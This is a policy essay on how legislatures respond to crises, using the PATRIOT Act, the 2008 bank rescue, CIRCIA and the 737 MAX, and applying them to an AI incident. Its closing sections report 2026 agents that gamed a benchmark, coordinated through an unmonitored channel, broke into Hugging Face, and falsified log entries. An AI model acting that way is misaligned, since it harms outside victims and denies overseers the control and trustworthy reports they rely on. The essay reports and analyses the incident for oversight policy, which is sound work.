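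Some of these harms fit Birkland's definition well. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a city's hospitals, the harm would be sudden and concentrated, and everyone would hear of it that day. A bank run could be nearly as quick. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University reminded the panel that Silicon Valley Bank had failed within 48 hours, although AI was not the cause. Other harms fit less well. Even a severe harm may not open a political window if it is gradual, people dispute its cause, or only the developer knows about it.

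Officials learn of gradual harms mainly through indicators. If AI slowly reduces hiring or damages people's mental health, there may be no single day when the public and policymakers both discover the problem. Such harms can still prompt a response. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a true focusing event, since it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts, but they found that it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the media. They also note that indicators that accumulate quickly can have much the same effect as a sudden disaster, as they did when swine flu spread in 2009. Governments could track that outbreak because they already had systems for counting flu cases, and they would need similar systems to track harms from AI.

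Disputes about causes let opponents of a measure argue for a different one. According to DeLeo and colleagues, when an issue is already highly contested, rival groups may flood the debate with their own versions of the problem and its solution. After a cyberattack, one side might blame the AI model and the other the victim's outdated software, and both could be right. Evidence of harm to children can also be hard to get. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute told the Dublin panel that it took whistleblowers and internal company studies to produce enough evidence for action on social media. He expects evidence about chatbots to be even harder to get, because the conversations are often one-to-one.

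A harm that only the developer knows about cannot be a focusing event until someone reveals it. Wilkinson and colleagues write that developers have strong commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do, and strong security reasons not to disclose vulnerabilities. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face has an outside victim who may notice it, but if a company discovers a dangerous ability in its own tests, there may be no outsider to report it. This is another reason to treat reporting duties differently from more tailored measures. A duty to report serious incidents would make the public more likely to hear of a problem, which would raise p for every other measure the government has postponed. If the government postpones the reporting duty too, it may never learn that it is time to act.

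### Would a warning shot slow the race?

A warning shot is a limited disaster that alerts people to a much larger danger. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a warning shot would not make AI developers slow down voluntarily. Some advocates of waiting may hope for such a slowdown, which would give a legislature time to write a good rule.

Tan models two players, each a sovereign state, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the cognitive work that people can). Deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V, and the player who deploys second gets a share S of that value. If the AI is unsafe, both players suffer a catastrophe of cost D, whichever of them deployed it. Their expected payoffs are:

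Deploying first = (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

Coming second = S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)·D, is the same in both payoffs, so a player comparing them can ignore it and will prefer to deploy first whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)·π).

For example, suppose that the winner takes everything (S = 0), I is 10, π is 0.5 and V is 50. If D is 100, deploying first is worth −35 and coming second is worth −50, so deploying first is better by 15. If a warning shot then raises both players' estimate of D to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −485 and −500, and deploying first is still better by 15. Either way, a player deploys once V exceeds 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds 120 in the first case and 1,020 in the second. Tan calls the range between 20 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

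A warning shot can even speed up the race if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a player believes its own AI would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4, deploying first seems to reduce the risk. This apparent reduction adds 0.1 × D to the advantage of going first, which is 10 when D is 100 and 100 when D is 1,000.

The result holds only if the winner takes almost the entire prize and the rival is about to deploy an equally risky system, so that holding back prevents nothing. If both players could wait, each would compare deploying with a future in which nobody had deployed yet, and D would matter again. Tan acknowledges a 2025 RAND study that models the choice before the race has begun and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. He also assumes that a warning shot changes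 beliefs about D. The players might instead learn from it that their systems are less reliable than they had thought, which would lower π. In the example, if π fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the value at which a player deploys would double from 20 to 40. With V at 50 they would still race, but with V between 20 and 40 such a shock could stop them.

Tan thinks a warning shot would work if it were severe enough to make players and regulators change the payoffs. For example, a regulator could require a developer to post a large deposit before deployment and forfeit it if the system lacked an independent safety certificate. Or an agreement could guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example with D at 100, a share of about 45 percent would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both players together.

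Wilkinson and colleagues are more hopeful that a crisis would bring such changes. They agree that competition between the United States and China now blocks binding agreements, but argue that a crisis can weaken vetoes and make inaction untenable. Their examples include the nuclear safety agreements after Chernobyl and the new banking rules after 2008. In the financial crisis, they say, governments had a reason to cooperate because all the major economies suffered at once. But in Tan's model, where countries race for permanent dominance, harm that falls on everyone equally has no effect on the race. No country in 2008 could have gained permanent dominance by deregulating its banks first, so the historical cases do not show that a crisis would stop a race for it. Tan, however, does not show that the winner of the race for advanced AI would gain such dominance.

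The answer also depends on which companies a legislature can regulate. If the racing companies are all in one country, its legislature can change their payoffs by passing a law, and the main question is whether the politics stream allows it. If some are abroad, legislators may fear that a domestic rule would help a foreign rival win. A shock could then convince them that the danger is real without persuading them to vote for the measure.

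## Where the text of crisis laws comes from

Drafting a law is slow because someone has to define whom it covers, fit it to existing statutes, set penalties and deal with objections from the agencies that will run it. Legislators who have only a few weeks to act after a crisis therefore mostly start from text that somebody wrote earlier. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, found this in the financial rules that Congress passed after Enron collapsed, and British ministers drew on a draft bill for an influenza pandemic when COVID-19 arrived.

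In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm makes the stronger claim that existing proposals, established relationships and trusted people determine the content of crisis laws "almost entirely". The post offers three American examples, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the bank rescue of 2008 and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. All three drew on earlier work, but in one case that work included clauses the Senate had already passed, and in another it was a memo of options with no statutory text. A government that postpones an AI safety measure needs to know how much of it must be ready before a crisis.

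### Old and new powers in the PATRIOT Act

The PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers of surveillance, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September.

| Date in 2001 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 September | Terrorists attack New York and Washington |
| 13 September | The Senate adopts the Combating Terrorism Act as an amendment to a spending bill |
| 19 September | The Justice Department gives Congress its own draft |
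| 3 October | The House Judiciary Committee approves a different bill, 36 to 0 |
| 11 October | The Senate passes its bill, 96 to 1 |
| 12 October | The House passes a replacement for its committee's bill, 337 to 79 |
| 24 October | The House passes the final text, 357 to 66 |
| 25 October | The Senate passes it, 98 to 1 |
| 26 October | President George W. Bush signs it |

The Senate thus had a text within two days. Wong (2005) recounts in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* that senators received the amendment of 13 September half an hour before the debate, which lasted about 30 minutes. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, objected that no committee had held a hearing on it.

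The amendment's sponsors could move so quickly because parts of it had been proposed before. Jon Kyl, one of the sponsors, told the Senate that it carried out a recommendation of a national commission on terrorism, and that a bill the Senate had passed a year and a half earlier contained some of the commission's proposals. Wong writes that "nearly half" of the amendment's provisions had passed the Senate before, but his source is Kyl, who said only "some". Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of how many of the new powers had been proposed before, because several sections only ordered a report, for example on whether the National Guard was ready for a terrorist attack.

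Several powers in the final Act can be traced to earlier proposals. The clearest case is pen registers, devices that record which numbers a telephone calls but not what anyone says. In 2000 the Clinton administration asked Congress to extend them to the internet, and Kyl and Senator Charles Schumer proposed making a single court order valid nationwide. Congress passed neither proposal, but both were in the amendment of 13 September and in the final Act. Congress had also refused in 1996 to loosen the rules for roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another. It loosened them for criminal cases in 1998, and the PATRIOT Act extended roving wiretaps to foreign intelligence cases. A 1999 Senate bill on methamphetamine would have let police search a home and tell the owner later, but Congress dropped that clause. The Act's rules on money laundering resembled a bill that a House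 committee approved in 2000 but opponents blocked in the Senate.

Other provisions were largely new. Under a 1998 law, intelligence investigators could demand records from four kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms. The Act let them demand "any tangible things" from anyone. It also let the government use foreign intelligence wiretaps when intelligence was only "a significant purpose" of an investigation, rather than "the purpose", as the earlier statute had required. And it let the attorney general certify a foreigner as a suspected terrorist and hold him for up to seven days before charging him or starting to deport him. Congress did change the administration's proposal, which had asked for detention without a time limit. It also set many of the surveillance powers to expire in 2005, a date it later extended.

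The newer provisions arguably fitted the attack better than some of the old ones. The Hoover Institution's *Skating on Stilts* describes how investigators learned shortly before 11 September that an al-Qaeda terrorist had entered the United States, but their superiors forbade them to act because of rules separating intelligence from criminal work. The "significant purpose" clause weakened that separation. The power to search a home and tell the owner later had no connection with the attack, and police later used it mainly for other crimes. In fiscal year 2008, three of 763 requests for such warrants concerned terrorism.

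The House produced the most carefully negotiated text and then discarded it. Republicans and Democrats on its Judiciary Committee had agreed on a bill that would have ended the main surveillance powers after two years, and every member who voted on 3 October supported it. On the morning of 12 October, House leaders used the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, to replace that bill with a text close to the one the Senate had passed the night before. Members voted on it that day, though few had read it. Barney Frank, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the bill had not been through any committee and could not be amended on the floor. The leaders also skipped the conference where the two chambers normally reconcile their versions. According to a former aide to Leahy whom Wong cites, they did so because the administration feared that the conference's leaders might put the bill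 at risk.

### The Treasury's memo and its three pages

The bank rescue of 2008 became law even faster, although its drafters had less text to start from. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo on what to do if things got worse. Colleagues called it the "break the glass" plan. Swagel (2009) recalls that it went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. It listed four options: the government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a public guarantee. Kashkari and Swagel had a $500 billion fund in mind.

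All four options needed an act of Congress, and the Treasury did not dare to ask for one. Jester, Nason and Norton, who also worked at the Treasury, explain in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that officials feared a refusal might set off the collapse they wanted to prevent. Swagel thought Congress would agree only if officials announced that the financial system was about to fail, and that by then "it could well be too late." By contrast, asking Congress for the power to shut down an AI model does not make the model more dangerous, so legislators who want such a power can prepare for it in public.

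Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG the next day. On the morning of 18 September, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke joined a conference call to sketch an intervention, as the Los Angeles Times' *Suddenly, those bailout buckets looked too small* recounts. They briefed congressional leaders that night. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund to buy mortgage-related assets. One section would have barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions.

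gabsherm seems to confuse the proposal with the memo in saying that the Treasury had drafted these three pages months before the crisis hit. Swagel's chart of the crisis puts the drafting of the legislation after the failures of Lehman and AIG, and the spring memo he describes is a list of options. The size of the fund had also changed. The confusion may have come from the White House. Roll Call's *White House Dispatches Team to Push Economic Bill* (2008) reports that Tony Fratto, the White House deputy press secretary, said officials had drawn up the plan as a contingency over the previous weeks and months. In the transcript of the same briefing, the White House's *Press Gaggle Via Conference Call with Deputy Press Secretary Tony Fratto* (2008), he denies that anyone had put the programme together hastily. Fratto was answering complaints that lawmakers had only days to study the plan, so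 he had reason to stress the preparation. His statement is fair if it refers to the idea of buying bad assets, but it is not evidence that a bill existed. The memo itself came before the September panic but after the crisis had begun, since Swagel dates the first phase from August 2007.

Congress kept the core of the proposal and added a great deal to it. Within days, Senator Christopher Dodd and Barney Frank, who by then chaired the House Financial Services Committee, had their own versions, and the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2008) was tracking how the three sides were converging. Negotiators added a new inspector general, a congressional oversight panel, limits on executive pay, and warrants, which gave the government the right to buy shares in any firm that sold it assets. On 29 September the House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell 8.8 percent that day.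 The Senate then added energy incentives and tax breaks unrelated to banking. According to Richards, Layton & Finger (2020), another law firm, these added an estimated $150 billion to the cost and brought the bill to 451 pages. The House passed it on 3 October by 263 votes to 171, and Bush signed it the same day, 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy.

Some of the additions worked against the purpose of the law. Congressional staff insisted that the Treasury should not pay more for a security than the seller had paid. Swagel points out that without this rule, a hedge fund could have taken bad assets off a bank's books sooner by buying them immediately and selling them to the Treasury later at a profit. He had defended the Treasury's plan in public and is not a neutral judge, but his objection is sound.

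The Treasury never made the asset purchases it had asked Congress to fund. Its staff expected even small test auctions to have to wait until December, and markets were still falling in October. The final law also let the secretary buy any other financial instrument if he judged the purchase necessary for financial stability. Jester and colleagues, who had doubted the asset plan, had wanted broad authority of this kind. On 13 October the Treasury used that authority to get the nine largest banks to accept government investment, and a month later Paulson cancelled the asset purchases.

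Buying shares in banks had been one of the four options in the spring memo, so the preparation was useful even though officials first chose another. The broad definition let them correct that choice without a new vote, but it also meant that members of Congress had voted for one programme and got another. Swagel insists that Paulson had truly intended to buy assets, and says a proposal to buy bank shares would have won no Republican votes in the House.

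### Fifteen months from SolarWinds to a reporting law

The third case is closer to AI, because the measure was a duty to report incidents. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to propose a national strategy against cyberattacks. Four of its members were sitting legislators, including its co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher. Its March 2020 report made more than 80 recommendations, including a national law on reporting cyber incidents. The commission later published draft legislation for many of the recommendations.

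On 13 December 2020, nine months after the report, the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates, and the hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had used the code to enter the networks of several federal agencies. The government learned of the operation because FireEye, a security company, found it while investigating a theft of its own tools and chose to disclose it, although no general federal law required it to.

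The Solarium Commission had therefore recommended a remedy for this gap before most people knew about it, but Congress still took 15 months to pass a law. In July 2021, leading members of the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed requiring companies to report within 24 hours. A rival bill from the leaders of the Senate Homeland Security Committee allowed 72 hours, and the House had its own version. By then a ransomware attack had shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, drawing attention to ransom payments. Negotiators tried to put a compromise into the annual defence bill, but it was left out in December 2021 because of a dispute over which companies would have to report ransom payments. The Senate passed a reporting bill on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine and officials began to warn of retaliation by hackers. The Cyber Incident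 Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, known as CIRCIA, became law on 15 March as part of a government spending bill.

CIRCIA requires companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In the SolarWinds case, it would have helped only once a victim discovered the hackers, who stayed hidden for most of 2020. The reporting duty also did not take effect when the law was signed, and companies still had no duty under it to report a breach three years later. It first needed a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which published a proposal in April 2024 and then missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version.

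gabsherm credits the commission with a large share in CIRCIA and adds that the government implemented roughly 80 percent of its recommendations over the following five years. The second figure says little about SolarWinds, since agencies and Congress could have adopted many of the recommendations without a shock. Congress did in fact enact more than 20 of them in a defence bill that both chambers passed within days of the discovery and that negotiators had finished before it.

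### What made the drafts usable

| | PATRIOT Act | Bank rescue | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from shock to signature | 45 days | 18 days | 15 months |
| What existed before the shock | Clauses from earlier bills and requests | A memo with four options | A commission's recommendation |
| Main authors of the early work | Justice Department officials and senators | Treasury officials | A commission that included four legislators |
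| Fit with the problem | Good for information sharing, poor for some search powers | Poor for asset purchases, better once the Treasury bought bank shares | Good for late reporting, poor for undetected break-ins |

Urgency explains how fast Congress acted better than the existence of a finished text does. The bank rescue had the least text behind it and passed first, while a commission with members in both chambers waited well over a year for its reporting law. In 2008 every day of delay did visible damage in the markets, whereas after SolarWinds the damage was already done and mostly secret. Early drafting had more influence on what the laws contained than on when they passed. In the earlier model's terms, this suggests that a draft may raise p, the chance that a legislature acts, less than it raises f, the share of the benefit that the law secures, and that it raises f only if it suits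 the event.

The three cases are weak evidence about p, however, because Congress passed a law in all of them. They leave out the drafts that Congress ignored after other shocks.

Access mattered in every case. The people who supplied the early work were officials or legislators, as gabsherm also notes, and they already had access to the committee chairs. Outsiders with good ideas did worse. In September 2008 many academic economists argued for putting capital into banks directly, which the Treasury soon did. Swagel says their arguments helped when Paulson changed course, but they had no effect on the proposal he sent to Congress. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, suggested turning bank debt into shares, which would have required a change to bankruptcy law. Swagel thought this was hopeless because the last major change to that law had taken years of debate, which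 a new one would have reopened. A proposal is therefore less ready than it looks if it depends on amending another law that the parties have already fought over.

A better draft can also lose to one whose backers have more access to decision-makers. The House committee's bill of October 2001 had unanimous support, a shorter time limit and more scrutiny than the text that replaced it, but the House leadership and the administration preferred the replacement and controlled the schedule. In 2008, rival drafts improved the Treasury's proposal by adding oversight, but in 2021 they delayed a law that nearly everyone involved said they wanted. Someone who defers an AI measure should expect similar competition. By gabsherm's count, more than 3,500 registered lobbyists work on AI at the federal level, and an industry that wants weaker rules, or federal preemption (the overriding of state law), can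 keep its own bills ready for the same policy window.

For a postponed shutdown rule or reporting duty to be available after a crisis, somebody has to draft it during the wait, keep it up to date as the technology changes, and make sure that the people who control the agenda know it exists. The PATRIOT Act is a warning about failing to update a proposal. Congress had reasons for rejecting some of the surveillance clauses before 2001, but after the September 11 attacks their supporters could bring them back without answering those objections or showing that the clauses would have prevented the attacks.

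## Technical expertise in legislatures during a fast crisis

A draft written before a crisis helps only if lawmakers can judge whether it fits the event. After a technical failure, they have a few weeks to learn what happened, what caused it, whether it is likely to recur, and which rule would have prevented it.

If legislators misunderstand what caused an incident, they can require the wrong safeguards. After the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, Congress might require stronger sandboxes if one agent had escaped through a flaw in its sandbox. If hundreds of agents had cooperated through a channel that their developer was not watching, Congress might require developers to keep agents apart and monitor what they share. Neither rule would address the cause if training had taught the agents to behave this way.

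### Who can tell lawmakers what happened

| Who | What they know | What interest they have |
|---|---|---|
| Committee staff | The law, the rival bills and the likely votes, but usually little engineering | Their chair's agenda, and sometimes a later job in the industry |
| Congress's research services | Earlier cases and published science | Keeping the trust of both parties, which makes them cautious |
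| Agencies | Whatever the law lets them collect, and how a rule would work in practice | Their budgets, their past decisions and the president's policy |
| Outside researchers | How such systems tend to fail, and the details if a company shares them | Their funders, their own policy aims and their access to companies |
| The company responsible | Its logs, its models and what its engineers intended | Avoiding liability, cost and embarrassment |
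| The company harmed | What happened on its own computers | Showing that it responded well |

The company responsible usually knows most about the event and has the strongest reason to describe it favourably. House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks the industry should help write the rules because it knows more than Congress. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports that he told CNN in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers and that any regulation had to be a partnership with them. The developers do know more, but a legislature that gets both the facts and the remedy from companies cannot tell their technical objections from their commercial ones.

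Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), in *Governance at a Crossroads*, also favour a partnership, after interviewing industry leaders, members of Congress and staff. They want government and industry to set standards together and private auditors to check compliance, with safeguards to stop companies from capturing the arrangement. Government would still need someone who can read an audit and notice what the auditor left out.

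Agencies are not always neutral either, because they may have approved the product that failed or had a similar failure themselves. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government. *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), an event notice from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists it among the organisations that reported incidents like OpenAI's that summer.

### Congress's own experts

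Congress created its own technical agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The office worked under a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. It produced about 750 reports, on subjects from missile defence to genetic testing. By the end it had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year.

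A revived Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would not by itself solve the problem of a fast crisis. The original OTA's large studies often took more than a year, and critics complained that they arrived after the vote. Its staff were probably more useful in an emergency than its reports, because people who had spent years on a subject could brief a committee the next day.

Congress cut other staff at around the same time. House committee staff fell from roughly 2,100 in 1993 to fewer than 1,300 in 1995 and has not returned to the earlier level. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions but does not recommend policies, shrank from about 800 people in 1990 to about 600 in 2015. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, went from about 5,000 to about 3,000 over the same period. Meanwhile the work grew, and Carvão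 and colleagues counted 150 AI-related bills in the 2023–2024 Congress alone.

GAO has since rebuilt part of the lost capacity. In January 2019 it opened a science and technology team of about 50 people, and the team grew to more than 100 within a few years. It writes two-page explainers as well as long assessments. The team is closer to OTA than anything else Congress now has, but a full assessment takes far longer than a political window is likely to last.

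Fellowships bring scientists and engineers into Congress temporarily. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one since 1973, and TechCongress placed its first two technologists in congressional offices in 2016. Its founder, Travis Moore, said then that he had found only seven people with formal technical training among some 3,500 legislative staff. His count was informal and he was promoting a remedy, but it suggests how few there were. Fellows cost little and are already working in Congress when a crisis starts, but they leave after a year or two, and an outside funder often pays them. In 2023 critics objected to AI fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service because its main backer, Open Philanthropy, had strong views on the rules that Congress was considering. Horizon says its fellows work independently of its funders.

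The British Parliament has had a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology since 1989. It is much smaller than OTA was and mainly writes four-page briefings, often with doctoral students on three-month placements. When COVID-19 arrived, it invited researchers to join a database of experts whom Parliament could consult, and thousands signed up. A list like this costs little and would be even more useful if a legislature compiled it before the crisis. But Parliament needs less expertise of its own than Congress, whose members often have to write laws themselves. British ministers draft nearly all the laws that pass, with help from the civil service, so members of Parliament mostly have to find faults in the government's text.

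### The price of a vague phrase

For forty years, a Congress that lacked expertise could leave a phrase vague and let an agency work out the details. Under a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron*, a court that found a statute ambiguous accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's technical reasoning persuasive.

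Suppose, for example, that the Department of Homeland Security read the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for "structured testing" as ending when an agent leaves its test and enters another company's computers. Before 2024, a court that found the phrase ambiguous would probably have accepted this reading. Now a company could sue and ask the judge to decide the best reading instead, and the department might not know for years whether its rule would stand. If courts disagreed, the same kind of breach could count as an incident in one part of the country but not in another.

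Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so clearly, for instance by letting a secretary define "incident" and update the definition. The Kill Switch Act's yearly revisions partly serve this purpose. Delegating a definition takes less engineering knowledge than writing one, though the drafters still have to foresee which terms will go out of date. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in the case, used a future AI law as her example during oral argument and said that Congress could hardly see a week ahead on the subject.

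### Twenty-one months after the second crash

Congress took much longer to legislate after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes than it had after the attacks of 11 September or the failure of Lehman Brothers. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. President Trump signed a law on aircraft certification on 27 December 2020, about 21 months after the second crash.

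The agency in charge, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew much sooner that another crash was likely. By early December 2018 it had estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public learned of the estimate only a year later, at a House hearing. The FAA had certified the plane, so telling Congress that the MAX was unsafe would have meant judging its own work.

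Several groups then investigated. Indonesia published its findings on the Lion Air crash in October 2019. The same month, a panel with experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported on how the FAA had certified the plane. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, had already questioned Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. The House transportation committee held five hearings and collected about 600,000 pages of documents in its own 18-month inquiry.

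A law on the Boeing 737 MAX written in the spring of 2019 would probably have dealt with sensors, software and pilot training. The investigations pointed to a deeper problem in how Boeing and the FAA shared certification work. Boeing had made MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA had not always passed on what they knew. Only weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more to manufacturers. The 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA, gives the agency more control over the company employees who act for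 it, and penalises managers who put pressure on them.

This care added little risk after March 2019 because the FAA could ground the plane. It did so three days after the second crash and kept the MAX grounded until November 2020. Grounding was expensive for Boeing and the airlines, but no passenger was exposed to the fault while Congress studied it. The earlier wait did far more harm because the FAA left the plane in service while investigators worked on the Lion Air crash, and the second crash came 132 days after the first.

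In the earlier model, f is the share of the benefit that a late law secures. Investigation raises f by improving the law's design, and delay lowers it. Suppose a quick law would secure 60 percent of the benefit and a well-investigated one 80 percent, and that each month without protection subtracts 2 percentage points. Investigating is then worthwhile for up to ten months. If a regulator can stop the danger in the meantime, the monthly loss is close to zero and lawmakers can take as long as they need. An AI measure that lets an agency order a temporary halt could therefore improve the more tailored rules that come later, even if the agency rarely used that power.

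Congress also had advantages after the MAX crashes that legislators may lack after an AI failure. The planes carried flight recorders, investigators knew which product to examine, and the victims' families kept lobbying Congress long after news coverage had declined.

### Six days inside OpenAI

No law entitles anyone to investigate an AI incident the way the Safety Board investigates a crash. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) pointed out that the public knew about the Hugging Face breach only because both companies had chosen to reveal it. Outside researchers also needed an invitation to investigate.

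OpenAI invited three outside experts, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They reached an agreement on 29 July, eight days after the disclosure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, 34 days after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill.

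It gives a much fuller account of what happened. OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through a specified flaw. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be broken into this way. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another through a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

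METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly assumed it would check how they had got their answers. Early accounts, including Fortune's, had said the models were trying to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce them. A law requiring developers to guard their answer keys better would not have addressed the main reason for the break-in. METR also found small-scale falsified entries in roughly 7 percent of the agents' logs, which matters for any rule under which a company uses logs to decide when to shut a system down.

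The researchers needed repeated visits to make these corrections. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back on 5 and 15 August, for six days in all. At first they had about 285 logs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They received a broader set only on the last visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until their final day there. If Congress had asked them to testify on 1 August, they would have given a sincere but partly wrong account.

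OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which left out much of what a legislator would want to know. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromised the company's own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the newspaper that this later compromise was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. METR could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR's findings are therefore strong on what happened and fairly strong on the immediate cause, but they provide much less evidence on whether it will recur and which rule would prevent it.

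The researchers could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, and could see OpenAI's infrastructure data only by asking for it. The logs did not record when each action took place, so METR had to estimate the times. METR also relied on AI agents to read most of the material. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that they had misled it.

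METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free computing credits for the investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the company removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It acknowledges that this affected some of its drafting choices but stands by its conclusions.

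Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, notes that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets to protect. The House transportation committee could use a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, in its inquiry into Boeing, whereas METR had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It also reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers misbehaved.

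Despite its gaps, the investigation proved useful in Congress. On 15 September, less than three weeks after it appeared, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking for legislation. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* shows that they relied heavily on METR's figures. The members also argued that Congress could not depend on "self-selected public reporting of incidents".

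### A briefing and a caucus

Most members of Congress will never read a 91-page technical report, so their understanding depends heavily on who explains it to them. CSIS and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) held a two-hour public briefing on 24 August, two days before METR published its report. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia gave the main speech, and Ian Reynolds, a policy manager at Hugging Face, gave the technical presentation. The programme listed nobody from OpenAI. Reynolds could describe the attack as his company had seen it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions outside forensic specialists and a report to law enforcement, so the company had good evidence from its own servers, but it was less able to explain what had gone wrong inside OpenAI.

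Briefings of this kind are quick to arrange, but the organisers often have policy requests of their own. LawAI (2026) used its account of the event to call for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more insight into how companies use their models internally. These requests are sensible, and Subramanyam made a similar complaint, telling reporters that he believed the breach was unprecedented but couldn't be sure because reporting was still voluntary. But a member who heard only this panel would have heard the case for new rules from people who already supported them.

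On 19 November, four months after OpenAI's disclosure, House members set up the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to react faster next time. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), a statement from Rep. George Whitesides's office, promises that the caucus will bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and staff after a significant incident. It will also suggest responses and help members who do not sit on the relevant committees. According to Lau and colleagues, the caucus will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what caused an incident.

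The AI safety caucus has the advantage of being bipartisan. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulating AI. One of the three co-chairs is also a Republican. A few members also have unusual technical training, including Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Bill Foster, a physicist. If the caucus keeps a current list of experts and agrees in advance on whom to call, it could save days when a crisis creates a chance to legislate.

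But a House caucus cannot hire its own staff, issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. It can invite a company to explain a failure, but the company can decline or send a lobbyist. The caucus also plans to make AI safety a national priority through op-eds and press events, which may make sceptical colleagues doubt that its briefings are neutral. Its own facts already need checking, since its launch statement blames the breach on "an experimental OpenAI agent", although METR had counted about 700 agents nearly three months earlier.

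A House select committee on AI with its own staff and subpoena power could do more. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule out creating one. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions.

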